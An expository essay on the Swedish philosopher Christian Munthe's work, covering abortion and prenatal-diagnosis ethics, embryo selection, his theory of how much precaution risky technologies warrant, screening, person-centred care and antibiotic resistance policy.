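# Christian Munthe: a Swedish philosopher's work on bioethics, precaution and the ethics of risk

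## Training in Stockholm and early work on reproductive ethics, 1986–2004

Christian Munthe, born in 1962, is a Swedish philosopher who has been professor of practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg since 2004. He works on the ethics of health care, reproduction, genetic technology, antibiotic resistance and technological risk, and he regularly advises public bodies in Sweden and abroad. The University of Gothenburg's *Curriculum Vitae* lists nine academic books and more than 70 articles and book chapters. Readers are most likely to come across him in bioethical debates over prenatal testing or patients' choices, or in the debate about how much a society should give up to protect itself from dangers it cannot yet measure. He began working on artificial intelligence late, and it is a small part of his work.

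Swedish universities split philosophy into two subjects. Munthe works in practical philosophy, which covers ethics, political philosophy and the theory of value and decision, while theoretical philosophy covers areas such as logic and knowledge. Bioethics is the study of the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise. A docent holds a Swedish qualification above the doctorate, roughly that of a reader or associate professor. Under the precautionary principle, society should act against a possible serious harm before anyone has proven it. Policymakers have adopted the principle for the environment and new technology, though critics have called it unclear and impractical. Munthe later built his own version of it.

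### Stockholm and the ethics of abortion

Munthe took a B.A. in philosophy and political science at Stockholm University in 1986 and stayed on as a doctoral candidate and junior lecturer. His main supervisor was Lars Bergström, and his other supervisor was Torbjörn Tännsjö, a utilitarian prominent in Swedish public debate. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Munthe received his Ph.D. in practical philosophy in 1993.

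Munthe worked on abortion throughout these years, and it was very probably the subject of his thesis. The external examiner at the public defence was Thomas Anderberg of Lund University, with whom he had already argued about abortion in print. In 1987 Anderberg and Ingmar Persson had published *Abortetik* ("Abortion Ethics"), an anthology that introduced the international philosophical debate to Swedish readers. Munthe (1989) reviewed it while still a doctoral student. He agreed with the editors that the Swedish debate had gone quiet because of political caution and a lack of rigour and philosophical training, not because anyone had solved the problem.

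The editors replied in *Abort och missförstånd* (1990) ("Abortion and Misunderstanding") that he had misread their afterword. They compared a foetus with a sleeping infant. Both have the potential for consciousness, but the foetus can realise it only if a woman carries it for months, with whatever discomfort that brings. If her discomfort outweighs any satisfaction the foetus has before birth, they argued, there is a kind of reason for abortion that does not apply to the infant.

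Munthe's own thinking comes through best in a long and very hostile review, written two years after his doctorate, of *Abortetik i ny dager* ("Abortion Ethics in a New Light") by the physician and philosopher Per Sundström (Munthe 1995). Sundström had presented as something of a discovery the distinction between whether an abortion is right and whether the state may use force to prevent it. Munthe replied that the distinction is basic but old, and that he had already argued from it in Swedish. Someone can think a particular abortion wrong and still think the law should leave the decision to the woman. Moving from the moral verdict to a law requires further premises about coercion. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work, a separate paper by Munthe explains how one can and cannot make that step.

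Sundström argued against abortion on the ground that it stops a person from coming into existence who would have had at least a tolerable life. His argument did not depend on the moral status of the foetus, and other considerations, such as severe suffering for the woman, could outweigh the loss. In his review, Munthe pointed out that women who seek abortions are often choosing between having a child now and having a different child later. If both children would have about equally good lives, the existence of one seems to make up for the loss of the other. If the later child would have a slightly better life, for example because the parents would be older and more mature, Sundström's premise appears to support the abortion.

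Munthe applied this reasoning to the uncomfortable case of Down's syndrome. Sundström had argued that the condition does not make a life bad enough to cancel the reason against abortion, and Munthe agreed. But if children with Down's syndrome live, on average, somewhat shorter and less pleasant lives than other children, the same premise seems to support ending the pregnancy and having another child instead.

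Sundström could hardly answer that the foetus already exists and the later child does not, having designed the argument not to depend on the foetus. In the review, Munthe also mentions another way out, which is to deny, as the philosophers David Gauthier and Michael Tooley do, that people whose existence depends on our choice have a claim on us when we make it. That removes the problem of interchangeable children, but also Sundström's objection to abortion. Munthe does not say whether he himself thought possible children replaceable. He seems to sympathise with the utilitarians, who at least have a theory of how to weigh such losses, and he defended Tännsjö against what he considered an almost grotesque misreading.

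Munthe also complained that Sundström described at length how women who have abortions think and feel but cited almost no research on it, although Swedish researchers had studied exactly that. In his own work, Munthe was by then turning to what people in the clinics had said.

### Gothenburg and prenatal diagnosis

In 1994 Munthe moved to the Centre for Research Ethics in Gothenburg, part of the city's Royal Society of Arts and Sciences, and worked there under Stellan Welin until 1997. Tännsjö, his former teacher, held a chair at the university from 1995 to 2001, so the two were again in the same city. Some of Munthe's work at the centre was not about reproduction. A 1996 article, for example, contrasted scientists' praise for openness with their habit of withholding results to secure the credit.

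Munthe's main work from these years was *The Moral Roots of Prenatal Diagnosis*, published in 1996 and reviewed in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* the following year. Swedish doctors had begun to test foetuses for disease and disability in the late 1960s. Before that, they could tell a couple with a hereditary condition in the family only the odds that a child would have it. In most cases, the test could show whether the foetus had the condition, so couples who would otherwise have given up on having children, or ended any pregnancy, could now risk a pregnancy.

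Critics saw prenatal testing as a continuation of the thinking behind Sweden's eugenic sterilisation programme. That programme was aimed mainly at people with intellectual disabilities and did not formally end until the mid-1970s, several years after prenatal testing began. Specialists tended to take the comparison as a personal insult. Munthe went through what the specialists had written when they established the practice, and interviewed leading specialists and critics from the period.

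Some of the same people were involved in both sterilisation and prenatal diagnosis. The Uppsala department that trained many of the Swedish pioneers kept the name Institute for Race Biology until 1959. Its head, Jan-Arvid Böök, supported sterilisation in the 1950s and later enthusiastically promoted prenatal diagnosis. He changed his mind about sterilisation and helped to undermine the scientific case for it, but because the policy might not serve its eugenic aim, not because it was coercive.

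The specialists' arguments are better evidence of purpose than shared personnel, which prove little about it. Munthe and his colleagues found two conflicting aims in those arguments. Specialists wanted to give women information to decide for themselves, but they also wanted prevention, meaning fewer children born with disease or disability. Prevention fails every time a woman declines the test, or takes it and has the child anyway, so anyone who measures success by prevention has a reason to influence her decision. Some specialists held that a woman should have to accept abortion in advance before she could have the test.

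Money made the conflict worse. In 1978 a medical article that justified prenatal diagnosis by the cost of caring for people with intellectual disabilities set off two years of protest. Munthe and his colleagues thought a specialist might mean several things by such an argument:

- Saving money is the overriding goal. The woman's wishes then hardly matter, and the way is open to something like the old sterilisation policy.
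- Saving money is a goal, but respect for the woman's decision limits what anyone may do to reach it.
- The argument is a tactic. Politicians complain that the service is expensive, and the specialist answers that it pays for itself.

They judged that specialists had mostly been using it as a tactic, partly because the published calculations never amounted to a full cost-benefit analysis and so could not have shown a net benefit to society. This reason does not depend on anyone's candour, which matters because motives are hard to recover after decades and the specialists had every reason to disown the harsher interpretations.

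This did not excuse the specialists. A doctor who argues on the politicians' terms to get funding may end up serving politicians who are willing to override patients. A free choice also takes more than accurate information. If the state cuts its support for disabled people, it in effect punishes parents who decline the test or continue the pregnancy, and the offer of a test starts to look like pressure. The ethical quality of a genetics clinic therefore depends partly on budgets it does not control. I think this is the most original point in the work, and it does not depend on who believed what in the 1960s.

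In a chapter on how Sweden came to regulate prenatal diagnosis, Anna Tunlid concludes that the official rules ended up defending women's reproductive rights and left little room for the idea that life is inviolable from conception. This is consistent with Munthe's account, since he worried about whether women had the conditions to use a right that the rules already gave them.

### Repairing a patient or choosing another

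In 1998 Munthe became docent and senior lecturer in practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg, and a year later he published *Pure selection*, a book on preimplantation genetic diagnosis. A British team had introduced the procedure in 1990. Doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, test the embryos for a genetic condition, and transfer only those without it to the womb. The book's subtitle refers to "choosing children without abortion" because nobody has to end a pregnancy.

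In *Genetic treatment and preselection*, Munthe explains why the procedure is not medical treatment in the normal sense, although it can look like ordinary preventive medicine. If doctors could repair a genetic defect that would cause a severe disease, the child who grew from that embryo would be healthy instead of ill. If they set the embryo aside and transfer another, they replace the potential patient with somebody else, who was never going to be ill and needs no treatment. In *The Ethics of Preselecting Children*, a later set of lecture slides, Munthe extends the point to prenatal testing, arguing that none of these methods can cure or prevent disease.

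This affects the case for each method. Gene repair leaves a child better off than that same child would otherwise have been, but selection does not, because the selected child would otherwise never have existed. The case for selection has to rest on something else, such as the parents' wish for a healthy child, or the thought that a healthy child is a better outcome than a different child who is ill, even if no one is better off for it. Philosophers call this last reason impersonal, in contrast to person-affecting reasons, which concern what is good or bad for someone in particular. Munthe had put the same problem to Sundström, about pregnancies rather than embryos. Bioethicists have not settled it, and *Medical treatment, genetic selection, and gene editing* (2024), in *The American Journal of Bioethics*, is presented in its subtitle as an attempt to get beyond the contrast between the two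 kinds of reason.

The distinction also bears on fears of eugenics. Repair changes a trait but keeps the same person, whereas selection determines who will exist. Munthe's slides present disability critics' objection that every use of selection expresses the view that disabled people are worth less. Yet selection can only pick among the embryos a couple produces, and gene therapy might one day go further. *Genetic treatment and preselection* treats as an open question which of the two methods the fear is better founded for.

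Embryo selection, which clinics already practise, is an intervention in the germ line, the genetic material that passes to descendants. Munthe asked why clinics should not also be allowed to use germ-line gene therapy, which, unlike selection, would treat somebody. The usual answer is that a botched alteration could harm later generations. This is a strong reason against the therapy while the technique is unreliable, but it is not an objection in principle. Opponents add that selection makes gene therapy unnecessary in most cases, but some couples cannot avoid a disease by selection.

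All of this assumes that discarding an embryo wrongs nobody. If the embryo is already the individual who would later fall ill, discarding it ends that individual's life. A popular reply is that an early embryo can still split into identical twins, so it cannot yet have the moral status of an individual. Munthe (2001) examined this reply in *Divisibility and the Moral Status of Embryos*. People had used the argument to defend views on abortion, contraception and embryo testing, and it had influenced the regulation of embryo research.

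### The National Council on Medical Ethics

In *Medicinsk etik är multidisciplinär* ("Medical Ethics Is Multidisciplinary"), a 1999 debate piece, Munthe argued that philosophers should bring critical reflection to medicine. He wrote that "this is how we do it" is as poor an argument as "this is what so-and-so says we should do", and warned against mechanically applying any doctrine, including utilitarianism, to cases.

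From 2000 to 2006, Munthe sat on the Swedish National Council on Medical Ethics, which advises the government and parliament on ethical questions in medicine. He also worked with clinicians on more detailed questions. In 2002, he and five co-authors, including the clinical geneticist Jan Wahlström, proposed ethical guidelines for preimplantation genetic diagnosis, according to the publication list on the University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe* page.

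Two years later he and ten co-authors published an analysis of genetic tests and personal insurance as an appendix to a government report on genetics, privacy and ethics. If insurers may see test results, people with bad results can lose their cover, and others may avoid useful tests because they fear losing theirs. But withholding the results from insurers lets people who know they are at high risk buy large policies at ordinary prices, at other customers' expense. Niklas Juth, one of the co-authors, was then writing a doctoral thesis on genetic information under Munthe's supervision. Munthe became full professor that year and had two years left on the council.

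## A theory of how much precaution is owed, 1997–2020

Munthe had accepted that the danger to later generations is a strong reason against germ-line gene therapy while the technique is unreliable. That leaves open how reliable it has to become, and how much illness people should put up with while researchers find out. By the late 1990s he was asking similar questions about technology in general.

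Munthe (1997), in *Teknikbeslut och ofrivilliga risker* ("Technology Decisions and Involuntary Risks"), discussed the permits politicians grant to industrial plants and whether it matters that the people exposed to the risks have not agreed to bear them. Many Danes, for example, objected that the danger zone around the Swedish nuclear plant at Barsebäck included Danish territory.

An undated paper, *Ethical problems of precautionarity*, is closer to his later theory. In it Munthe compares new technologies with drug trials. If doctors already know that a drug cures, continuing a controlled trial means that half the patients get a placebo, suffer more and die earlier for the sake of firmer evidence. Society does something similar when it holds back a technology with known benefits until somebody has proved it safe. Munthe asks how much damage we may cause in order to be safe and certain.

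Munthe (2011) answered this question at book length in *The Price of Precaution and the Ethics of Risk*. Part of the answer was older. In a footnote to the book's scale of more and less precaution, he cites the fifth chapter of a longer work of his from 1997 and a 1999 article by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

### Why precaution cuts both ways

The simplest precautionary rule would forbid anything that might cause a disaster. Since any option might, including carrying on as before, the rule would forbid them all. A rule that required certainty that no disaster will follow would have the same effect, since nobody can be certain of that. Nobody could act on either rule, a result Munthe calls decisional paralysis.

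He makes the same objection to the German thinker Hans Jonas, who held that we must never risk the extermination of humanity, however small the chance. In the encyclopedia entry *Precautionary Principle*, Munthe (2020) points out that every option carries some slight risk of extermination, so an absolute ban gets in the way of comparing the risks.

Safety measures and research use up money and time, can bring risks of their own, and make people wait for the benefits of a technology. Munthe calls these three drawbacks together the price of precaution.

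Munthe (2017), in *Precaution and Ethics*, quotes at length the book's example of a genetically modified crop. The crop would give a rich harvest without the toxins and artificial fertilisers that make modern farming so destructive, but scientists think it could also change the ecosystem in ways that would very seriously harm people and many animals. Pollution from the old methods continues while the crop is tested, and because researchers can always refine their evidence, a strict demand for proof could keep those methods going for ever. Munthe thinks most people would call that outcome "moral lunacy", but would find it just as preposterous to plant the crop on a large scale tomorrow without precautions. He concludes that the acceptable degree of precaution is somewhere in between, and wants a principle for finding it that applies equally to similar cases.

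Munthe doubts that the established ethical theories contain an account of how much precaution is owed. They mostly apply to actions whose nature or results we already know, whereas someone taking a risk needs to know whether it is defensible to do something that may turn out to be wrong. In the encyclopedia entry, he argues that rights theorists have to assume that exposing someone to a risk amounts to harming them, which is what they need to show. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have trouble explaining how to weigh a mere risk against an actual harm.

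### The requirement of precaution

In Munthe's *The Price of Precaution*, a set of slides from about 2015, his own principle comes out roughly as follows. When an activity may do great harm, we (or society) have a reason to make sure that it does not go ahead until someone has shown that its risks are not too serious. He calls this the requirement of precaution. Because it gives only a reason, which other reasons can outweigh, it does not by itself forbid anything, and so it avoids paralysis. It also leaves three things to settle:

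- Which possible harms count? Some theorists would ignore very unlikely harms altogether. Others would look only at how bad the harm could be. Munthe finds most such cut-offs more or less arbitrary. A low bar brings more technologies under review, and so raises the price of precaution before anyone has weighed a single risk.
- Which risks are too serious? This depends on the benefits and on the alternatives, and most of the theory concerns it.
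- What counts as showing that an activity is safe enough?

Risk analysts can weigh risks and benefits once they have estimates of them, but further research may always change those estimates in ways they can't predict, so it is hard to know when to stop. Munthe holds that there is always a moral reason to close a knowledge gap before deciding, but never a conclusive one. He therefore includes "wait and find out more" among the options in every choice and judges it like any other, by what would be lost and what it risks. With the crop, more is lost the longer the wait lasts and the more destructive the present farming is.

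Economists and decision theorists already calculate the value of information by comparing the cost of finding something out with how much it is likely to improve the decision. Munthe objects that they first need a standard of what makes a decision good. That seems right, but it is no reason to give up the calculation, and he accepts that a defensible ethical principle could be built into it.

### How much more harm should count

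Munthe places decisions on a scale from an extreme lack of precaution, where nobody takes the possible harm into account, to extreme precaution, where no benefit could justify the risk. Between them is what Hansson called risk neutrality, where an expected harm and an expected benefit of the same size cancel out ("expected" means multiplied by its probability). Munthe thinks anyone who gives harms less weight than that is irresponsible. Responsible decisions range from risk neutrality up to, but not including, extreme precaution.

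He thinks risk neutrality itself is often too lax. Suppose, for example, that present farming causes 100 units of pollution damage. A new crop would end the pollution but bring a 1% chance of an ecological disaster causing 6,000 units of damage, an expected harm of 60. A sterile version of the crop spreads less easily, so the chance of disaster falls to 0.25%. But farmers must buy new seed every year, which not all of them can afford, so half the pollution remains.

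| Option | Pollution | Expected harm from disaster | Total, equal weight | Total, disaster counts double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present farming | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| New crop | 0 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Sterile version | 50 | 15 | 65 | 80 |

The lowest total is best. A risk-neutral regulator would choose the new crop. If disasters count double, that crop becomes the worst of the three options and the sterile version the best. The ranking changes because only disasters get extra weight. If the regulator doubled every harm, including pollution, all the totals would double and the ranking would stay the same.

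Munthe uses two lotteries to argue for extra weight. One gives you an even chance of winning or losing €1, and the other does the same with €10,000. Both have an expected value of zero, so a risk-neutral person should be indifferent between them, but most people are not. Economists can answer that losing €10,000 usually hurts more than winning it helps, so the second lottery is worse even for someone who is neutral about risks to well-being.

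Munthe also gives a moral example in place of the one about money. He says it is better to risk breaking a small promise to a friend than to risk murdering the friend. A risk-neutral person would agree, because the murder is so much worse and there is no equally large benefit to offset it. These examples make it plausible that harm deserves extra weight, but they do not prove it. Munthe also appeals to the ordinary conviction that harming someone is worse than failing to give them a benefit of the same size, which is a better argument.

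### The "good enough" option

The extra weight could rise with the size of the harm, as in the last column of the table. The book discusses an approach of this kind as simple progressiveness, but Munthe prefers what he calls relative progressiveness, in which the weight depends on whether the situation contains a "good enough" option, one with an acceptable mix of risks and chances. If it does, the risks of the other options become harder to justify.

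Suppose the sterile crop is good enough. The disaster risk of the ordinary new crop then counts double, which brings its total to 120, while the sterile version stays at 65. Now suppose that no sterile version exists and that present farming is bad enough to be unacceptable. Because no option is good enough, the risk of disaster returns to its ordinary weight, and the new crop is the better choice, with a total of 60 against 100 for present farming. If the weight depended only on the size of the disaster, the new crop's total would still be 120, and farmers would have to go on polluting. The two approaches differ most in cases like this, where no option is good enough.

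A riskier option can still be the right choice when a good enough alternative exists, but it has to offer more than it would if harm were not doubled. If the expected harm from the new crop were 30 instead of 60, for example, doubling it would give 60, and the new crop would still be better than the sterile version.

Munthe concludes that people in dire circumstances may take risks that would be irresponsible in comfortable ones. In most of Europe, where present solutions are often satisfactory, an applicant should have to show much more before introducing a new risk, especially if the main benefit is that a company keeps its market share. But if a richer country could provide a safer solution for a poorer one and pay for it, the poorer country has a good enough option. The acceptable price of precaution then rises, and the richer country has a duty to pay it. If somebody does pay, this is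 a fairly good answer to critics' common complaint that precaution keeps useful technology from the poor.

A lot depends on what "good enough" means. Munthe says that an option can be satisfactory in one context and not in another, depending on what the alternatives offer, and in the slides he ties the standard to what the people affected stand to lose or gain. But "good enough" cannot simply mean the best option available, because then every situation, however desperate, would contain a good enough option, and dire circumstances would never justify more risk. If all three of a village's wells are contaminated, the least contaminated is the best option but may still make people ill. So he needs a standard that takes account of circumstances without depending on them entirely.

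The theory also handles thresholds awkwardly. A tiny improvement in the sterile crop could make it good enough, and the risks of the other crop would then count double, although that crop has not changed. Munthe knew the theory was unfinished here. A section of the book discusses the theory's problems, including the lack of numerical exactness, the size of the weight, and what makes a mix of risks and chances acceptable.

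### Daniel Steel's rival account

The publisher's page for Munthe's book quotes a reviewer who found his argument for the requirement of precaution convincing and his defence of its practical use plausible. This is weak evidence, because publishers choose quotations that praise the book. Munthe's exchange with Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science who published *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* a few years after Munthe's book, is more informative.

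Steel analyses any precautionary principle into three parts: how much we know about a danger, how bad the harm would be, and what precaution to take. He divides the requirement that the precaution be proportional into two conditions. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that supports a precaution not also rule it out. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

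Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, called Steel's book the best general philosophical treatment of precaution to date, but argued that efficiency does not settle how much precaution to take. One country might restrict a chemical at the first suspicion of harm, and another only after strong evidence. Even if both did so as cheaply as possible, the first would pay far more for safety. Which country has the better policy is an ethical question, and Steel had tried to avoid ethical theory.

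They also disagreed about paralysis, the problem of precautionary principles that forbid every option. Steel thought his consistency condition would rule out such principles and that Munthe had misunderstood it. Munthe replied that the condition tests particular precautions, not principles. A principle that forbade everything could never justify a precaution, he argued, but that alone would not show it to be mistaken, just as the absence of unicorns would not show a rule against needlessly torturing them to be mistaken. Munthe's own condition tests the principle itself, requiring that a plausible one not systematically forbid every option.

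Steel justifies taking precautions by pointing out that people have often caused great and avoidable harm while the evidence of danger was incomplete. Munthe objects that this assumes they took too little precaution, which one can't say without a view about how much is right. I think his objection succeeds but gives him only a small advantage. He can say what should raise or lower the amount of precaution owed, but the size of the extra weight is still a matter of judgement.

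Munthe wanted to give Steel's theory an ethical foundation more than to replace it, and he later adopted some of it. In the 2020 encyclopedia entry he uses Steel's distinction between epistemic precaution, which concerns how much we need to know before we decide, and the ethics of risk, which concerns the mixes of risks and chances we may accept given what we know. Steel treats the first mainly as a problem about evidence. Munthe insists that it is also an ethical problem, because waiting for evidence always has a downside for somebody.

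### Advice on biotechnology in Switzerland

The Swiss Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology wanted an analysis of how to apply a precautionary principle to new biotechnologies, and Munthe began the study in November 2016. He presented a draft at a workshop in May 2017, where Nicolas de Sadeleer of Saint-Louis University in Brussels added a legal perspective. Munthe submitted the final report in June, and the committee drew on the workshop for its own report.

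The commission was about new biotechnology, and Munthe disagreed with that starting point. Whether a technology is new makes little difference to how dangerous it is, he argued. We know less about new methods at first, but we also tend to overestimate how safe the familiar ones are. He suggested that regulators look at five features instead:

- how fine the level is at which the technology intervenes, from landscapes down to atoms;
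- how complex the system is that it affects;
- how far its effects spread and how long they last;
- whether anyone can reverse them;
- how well we understand the technology in its real setting, including the economics of its use.

Munthe recommended technology-neutral regulation, in which the rules depend on the risks and the gaps in knowledge rather than on the method used. Laws on genetically modified organisms were an example of what he wanted to change. Gene editing can produce the same kind of organism as older genetic engineering without leaving foreign genetic material behind, so laws that define such organisms by that material may not cover the edited organism, even though the risks are the same.

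He also wanted regulators to consider the combined effects of products, not just each product separately. A single herbicide-tolerant crop may do little harm, but growing many such crops with the same herbicide for years can produce resistant weeds, and nobody assesses that risk if regulators review each crop on its own.

Munthe proposed a system in which any technology that is uncertain or dangerous enough goes to review. Reviewers would assess the benefits first, because if these are slim there is no need to go further. They could then permit the technology, permit it for a limited time or with safety measures, or ban it. If the main problem is ignorance, a moratorium usually makes more sense than a permanent ban, but it must allow the research needed to end it. Permanent bans on whole classes of technology suit the few cases where regulators know that the risks are very serious and the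 benefits small.

Munthe proposes that an older, riskier technology should eventually be abandoned when a better one arrives. He admits that this is politically the weakest part of his proposal. Companies and farmers who depend on an established method will resist much harder than the developers of something nobody uses yet, so regulators may have to let some older methods stay in use for longer. He also concedes that reopening international rules that treat genetic modification as a special case could destroy the agreement behind them.

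### Precaution as a virtue

The same year, Simon Knutsson and Munthe published *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals with Uncertain Sentience* in the *Journal of Agricultural and Environmental Ethics*. Sentience is the capacity to feel, for example, pain. With the modified crop, the uncertainty is about whether people and cattle will suffer, since nobody doubts that they can, but with some animals we do not know whether they can feel anything and so whether they can be harmed.

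Knutsson and Munthe treated precaution here as a virtue, a trait of good character. Munthe's 2020 entry mentions this as one of three explanations of what is wrong with deciding on poor information that one could have improved. Steel's explanation is that better information is a means to better decisions. In his 2011 book, Munthe had treated the failure as a moral consideration in its own right. On the virtue view, what matters is how a virtuous person would act.

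In the entry, Munthe writes that a regulator's character matters less than the quality of the evidence, the options and the results, and he did not build his account of public policy on the third view. Many environmental risks also come from millions of small contributions that make no noticeable difference individually. He therefore regards precaution as a public good that governments have to secure, sometimes by restricting people whose own conduct is almost harmless.

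By 2020 Munthe thought the debate had largely moved on from whether to be for or against precaution. The old objections that the principle was paradoxical and too costly had become tests for any good version of it. Philosophers still had to work out how to weigh reasons of precaution against other moral reasons, and when to stop collecting evidence. He found the second problem especially pressing for existential risks, which he had discussed in *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019).

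## Health care, antibiotics and advice to public bodies, 2004–2026

Munthe has written far more about health care than about precaution. He did much of this work while holding leadership posts. He headed the Gothenburg philosophy department from 2006 to 2008, led research until 2011 in the larger department that replaced it, and chaired the Swedish Philosophical Association in 2010 and 2011. His co-authors on health care include doctors, environmental scientists and his own former students. Much of their joint work is about policies that seem right at first but run into problems when patients, companies or hospitals react to them.

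### Screening

Niklas Juth, who finished his doctorate in 2005, wrote *The Ethics of Screening in Health Care and Medicine* (2012) with Munthe. They asked whether screening programmes serve society or the patient.

A screening programme offers a medical test to people who have not asked for one and mostly feel well. In *To screen or not to screen*, a review of the book, Louhiala (2013) contrasts this with the traditional ethos of medicine, in which a person goes to a professional with a problem. Someone who gets a letter from the health service has much less reason to put up with discomfort and risk than someone who has found a lump, and the test may cause a false alarm or lead to treatment for a disease that would never have troubled them.

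A programme also needs enough participants to improve the population's health, and full information about the drawbacks may persuade some people to stay away. That is no problem if the programme exists to serve the patient, but it looks like failure if the aim is to improve public health. Munthe had found much the same conflict in Swedish prenatal diagnosis, between preventing disability and giving women a choice.

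Juth and Munthe use genetic counselling as a model for informing people, and consider extending it so that the professional and the person invited to screening decide together. Their four main cases are prenatal tests that need no needle in the womb, newborn tests for fragile X syndrome (an inherited cause of intellectual disability), mammography, and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer.

The book ends with a sketch of an institutional approach, in which ethical standards depend on what an institution is for. Infectious disease control exists to protect everybody, so it may put pressure on individuals that would be out of place in reproductive care, which exists to help people with their own plans. The approach works well where people agree about the institution's purpose. In prenatal diagnosis even the specialists disagreed about the purpose, so nobody can use the approach to settle the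 conflict without first taking a side.

Munthe and Susanna Radovic later examined a more disturbing kind of screening, which would identify people at risk of committing crimes. The idea goes back to the criminologist Cesare Lombroso, and advances in genetics, neuroscience and psychiatry had revived it. In their abstract on PhilPeople, they count 27 variants of such screening.

### Patients who cannot carry out the plan

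Person-centred care starts from the patient's own situation and goals. It usually includes shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. In a 2010 paper, Lars Sandman and Munthe argued that it is far from clear how shared decision-making differs from older models. For example, a doctor can discuss every option with a patient and still make the final decision.

Another problem arises at home, where teenagers with type 1 diabetes check their blood sugar, adjust their insulin and plan their meals mostly on their own. Munthe studied their care with Marianne Törner, the philosopher Anders Herlitz, and Gun Forsander, a senior clinician in childhood diabetes care. According to a conference poster by Herlitz and Munthe, the researchers filmed 12 regular consultations and compared them with standard models of person-centred care.

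The poster uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. In the clinic, a teenager has the time and support to work out sensibly how to manage food, sleep and insulin. Later, the same teenager has to decide in seconds whether to skip lunch with friends or have a drink. Person-centred consultations concentrate on the slow decisions, although the quick ones determine how good the self-care is.

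In *The counseling, self-care, adherence approach to person-centered care and shared decision making* (2016), Herlitz, Munthe and colleagues want staff to pay more attention to whether patients have adopted the goals of treatment as their own, whether they notice when a choice matters, and what emotional feedback they get. A teenager scolded for every bad reading, for instance, may stop taking readings.

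This brings staff closer to shaping a young person's character. Herlitz and Munthe accept this because poor self-care threatens patients' future autonomy as well as their health. That defence is reasonable for teenagers but would be riskier for adults, since a doctor could treat any failure to follow advice as a sign of weak capacity. The proposal is for patients with limited capacities who must manage much of their own treatment. Twelve consultations can illustrate the problem but not show how common it is, and the researchers did not test whether their approach improves anyone's health.

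Staff often check whether patients know the facts about their disease. Munthe, his doctoral student Thomas Hartvigsson and Forsander argue that this can easily become destructive, and call the result "error trawling". A teenager whose every visit turns up more mistakes may end up less able to make decisions.

Leila El-Alti, another doctoral student, applied person-centred care to forensic psychiatry, where patients are often in hospital against their will. Munthe also joined a project on cancer care in Ethiopia, where patients wanted to be told more than their families and the public wanted them to know. A clinic that let families decide what to tell patients would therefore often go against the patients' wishes.

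### Antibiotic resistance

Bacteria that survive an antibiotic can spread, so a treatment that helps one patient may make the drug less effective for others. In 2016 Munthe became a founding member of the Centre for Antibiotic Resistance Research in Gothenburg. He has worked there with Joakim Larsson, who studies antibiotics in the environment, and the philosophers Niels Nijsingh and Erik Malmqvist.

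One proposal is to get new antibiotics to patients sooner. In a set of slides, *Should Drug Resistance Interventions Be Expedited*, Munthe lists requirements the authorities might relax, including proof of effect, risk assessment, ethical review and licensing. They could instead keep these requirements and give antibiotics priority.

Munthe and Nijsingh (2019), in *Cutting red tape to manage public health threats*, found strong reasons of principle for approving new antibiotics faster and on less evidence. This fits Munthe's theory of precaution, on which a riskier drug becomes easier to justify if existing drugs stop working and patients have no good enough option. But they hesitated because companies and others will respond to the new rules. For example, a company that can sell an antibiotic on thin evidence has less reason to collect better evidence, and makers of other drugs will want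 the same treatment. Faster approval could therefore backfire, but whether it would depends a lot on how a particular scheme rewards companies.

Doctors can also slow resistance by prescribing less, as long as patients do not get antibiotics elsewhere. In a Swedish pilot study, 20% of 500 people had obtained them without a prescription from a Swedish doctor. Because that sample was not representative, Munthe, Malmqvist and Rönnerstrand ran a larger online survey in September and October 2020, reported in *Non-prescription acquisition of antibiotics* (2022). They drew a sample from a standing panel of volunteers to match the population by age, gender and education. They received 4,243 responses, a participation rate of 57%.

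Only 97 respondents, or 2.3%, had obtained antibiotics without a Swedish prescription in the previous five years. Of these, 43% had a prescription from a doctor abroad, 28% had bought the drug abroad without one, 15% had got it from a friend or relative, and 9% had used an online pharmacy. Little more than 1% of all respondents had therefore obtained antibiotics without a prescription from any doctor. Just over 4% thought it likely that they would get antibiotics without a Swedish prescription in the next five years.

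The odds of having obtained antibiotics without a prescription were about nine times as high among people with very little trust in health care as among those with very much trust, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, health and recent contact with care. The estimate is rough because there were so few cases (95% confidence interval 3 to 27). Munthe and colleagues suggest that distrustful patients may look elsewhere when a doctor refuses them antibiotics, but their figures give this only limited support. Doctors' reluctance to prescribe was the highest-rated reason among people who expected to get antibiotics without a prescription in future, but only 5% of the 97 who had done so, about five people, said that a doctor had refused them. About half of the 97 gave a reason in their own words, and nearly all of those answers concerned being abroad.

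They also expect controls on prescribing to work less well in countries where people trust health care less. This is plausible, but a survey of one high-trust country cannot test it.

### The sustainability principle

Antibiotic factories can release large amounts of residue that drives resistance, and a factory that doesn't treat its waste can sell more cheaply than one that does. A health service that buys the cheaper of two equivalent drugs gets more care for its money this year but helps make antibiotics less effective later. Munthe, Fumagalli and Malmqvist (2020), in *Sustainability principle for the ethics of healthcare resource allocation*, argue that the established principles for allocating health care resources cannot deal with this trade-off.

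Those principles favour patients with greater need and treatments with better expected effects. They also require treating equal claims equally and forbid spending more than necessary. Health services usually apply them to one year's budget at a time, and so tend to ignore harm to later budgets. Munthe and colleagues use the term "negative dynamics" for cases where a decision justified by the principles today reduces the good that health care can do later. They find the same pattern in drug shortages, because buyers who look mainly at price give suppliers no reason to invest in reliability. Their remaining example is very expensive drugs with weak or uncertain effects. The money spent on them would have met more need elsewhere, so more unmet need carries over to the following year.

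Under their sustainability principle, such effects count to some extent against a decision. A health service could apply it in several ways:

- as a limit, ruling out decisions that are too unsustainable;
- as one consideration to weigh against need and expected effect;
- as a reason to save part of this year's budget to make up for later losses;
- as a reason to pay into an insurance scheme against those losses.

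The principle can seem unfair to patients. If two groups are equally ill and would benefit equally from treatment, but one needs an antibiotic from a polluting factory, that group could lose out for a reason that has nothing to do with them. Munthe and colleagues reply that saving and insurance avoid the problem, since they take effect before anyone divides the money among patients. They add that ignoring sustainability is also unfair, because a patient in ten years may have to go without a treatment that an equally ill patient gets today. They leave open which kind of equality should take priority when the two conflict.

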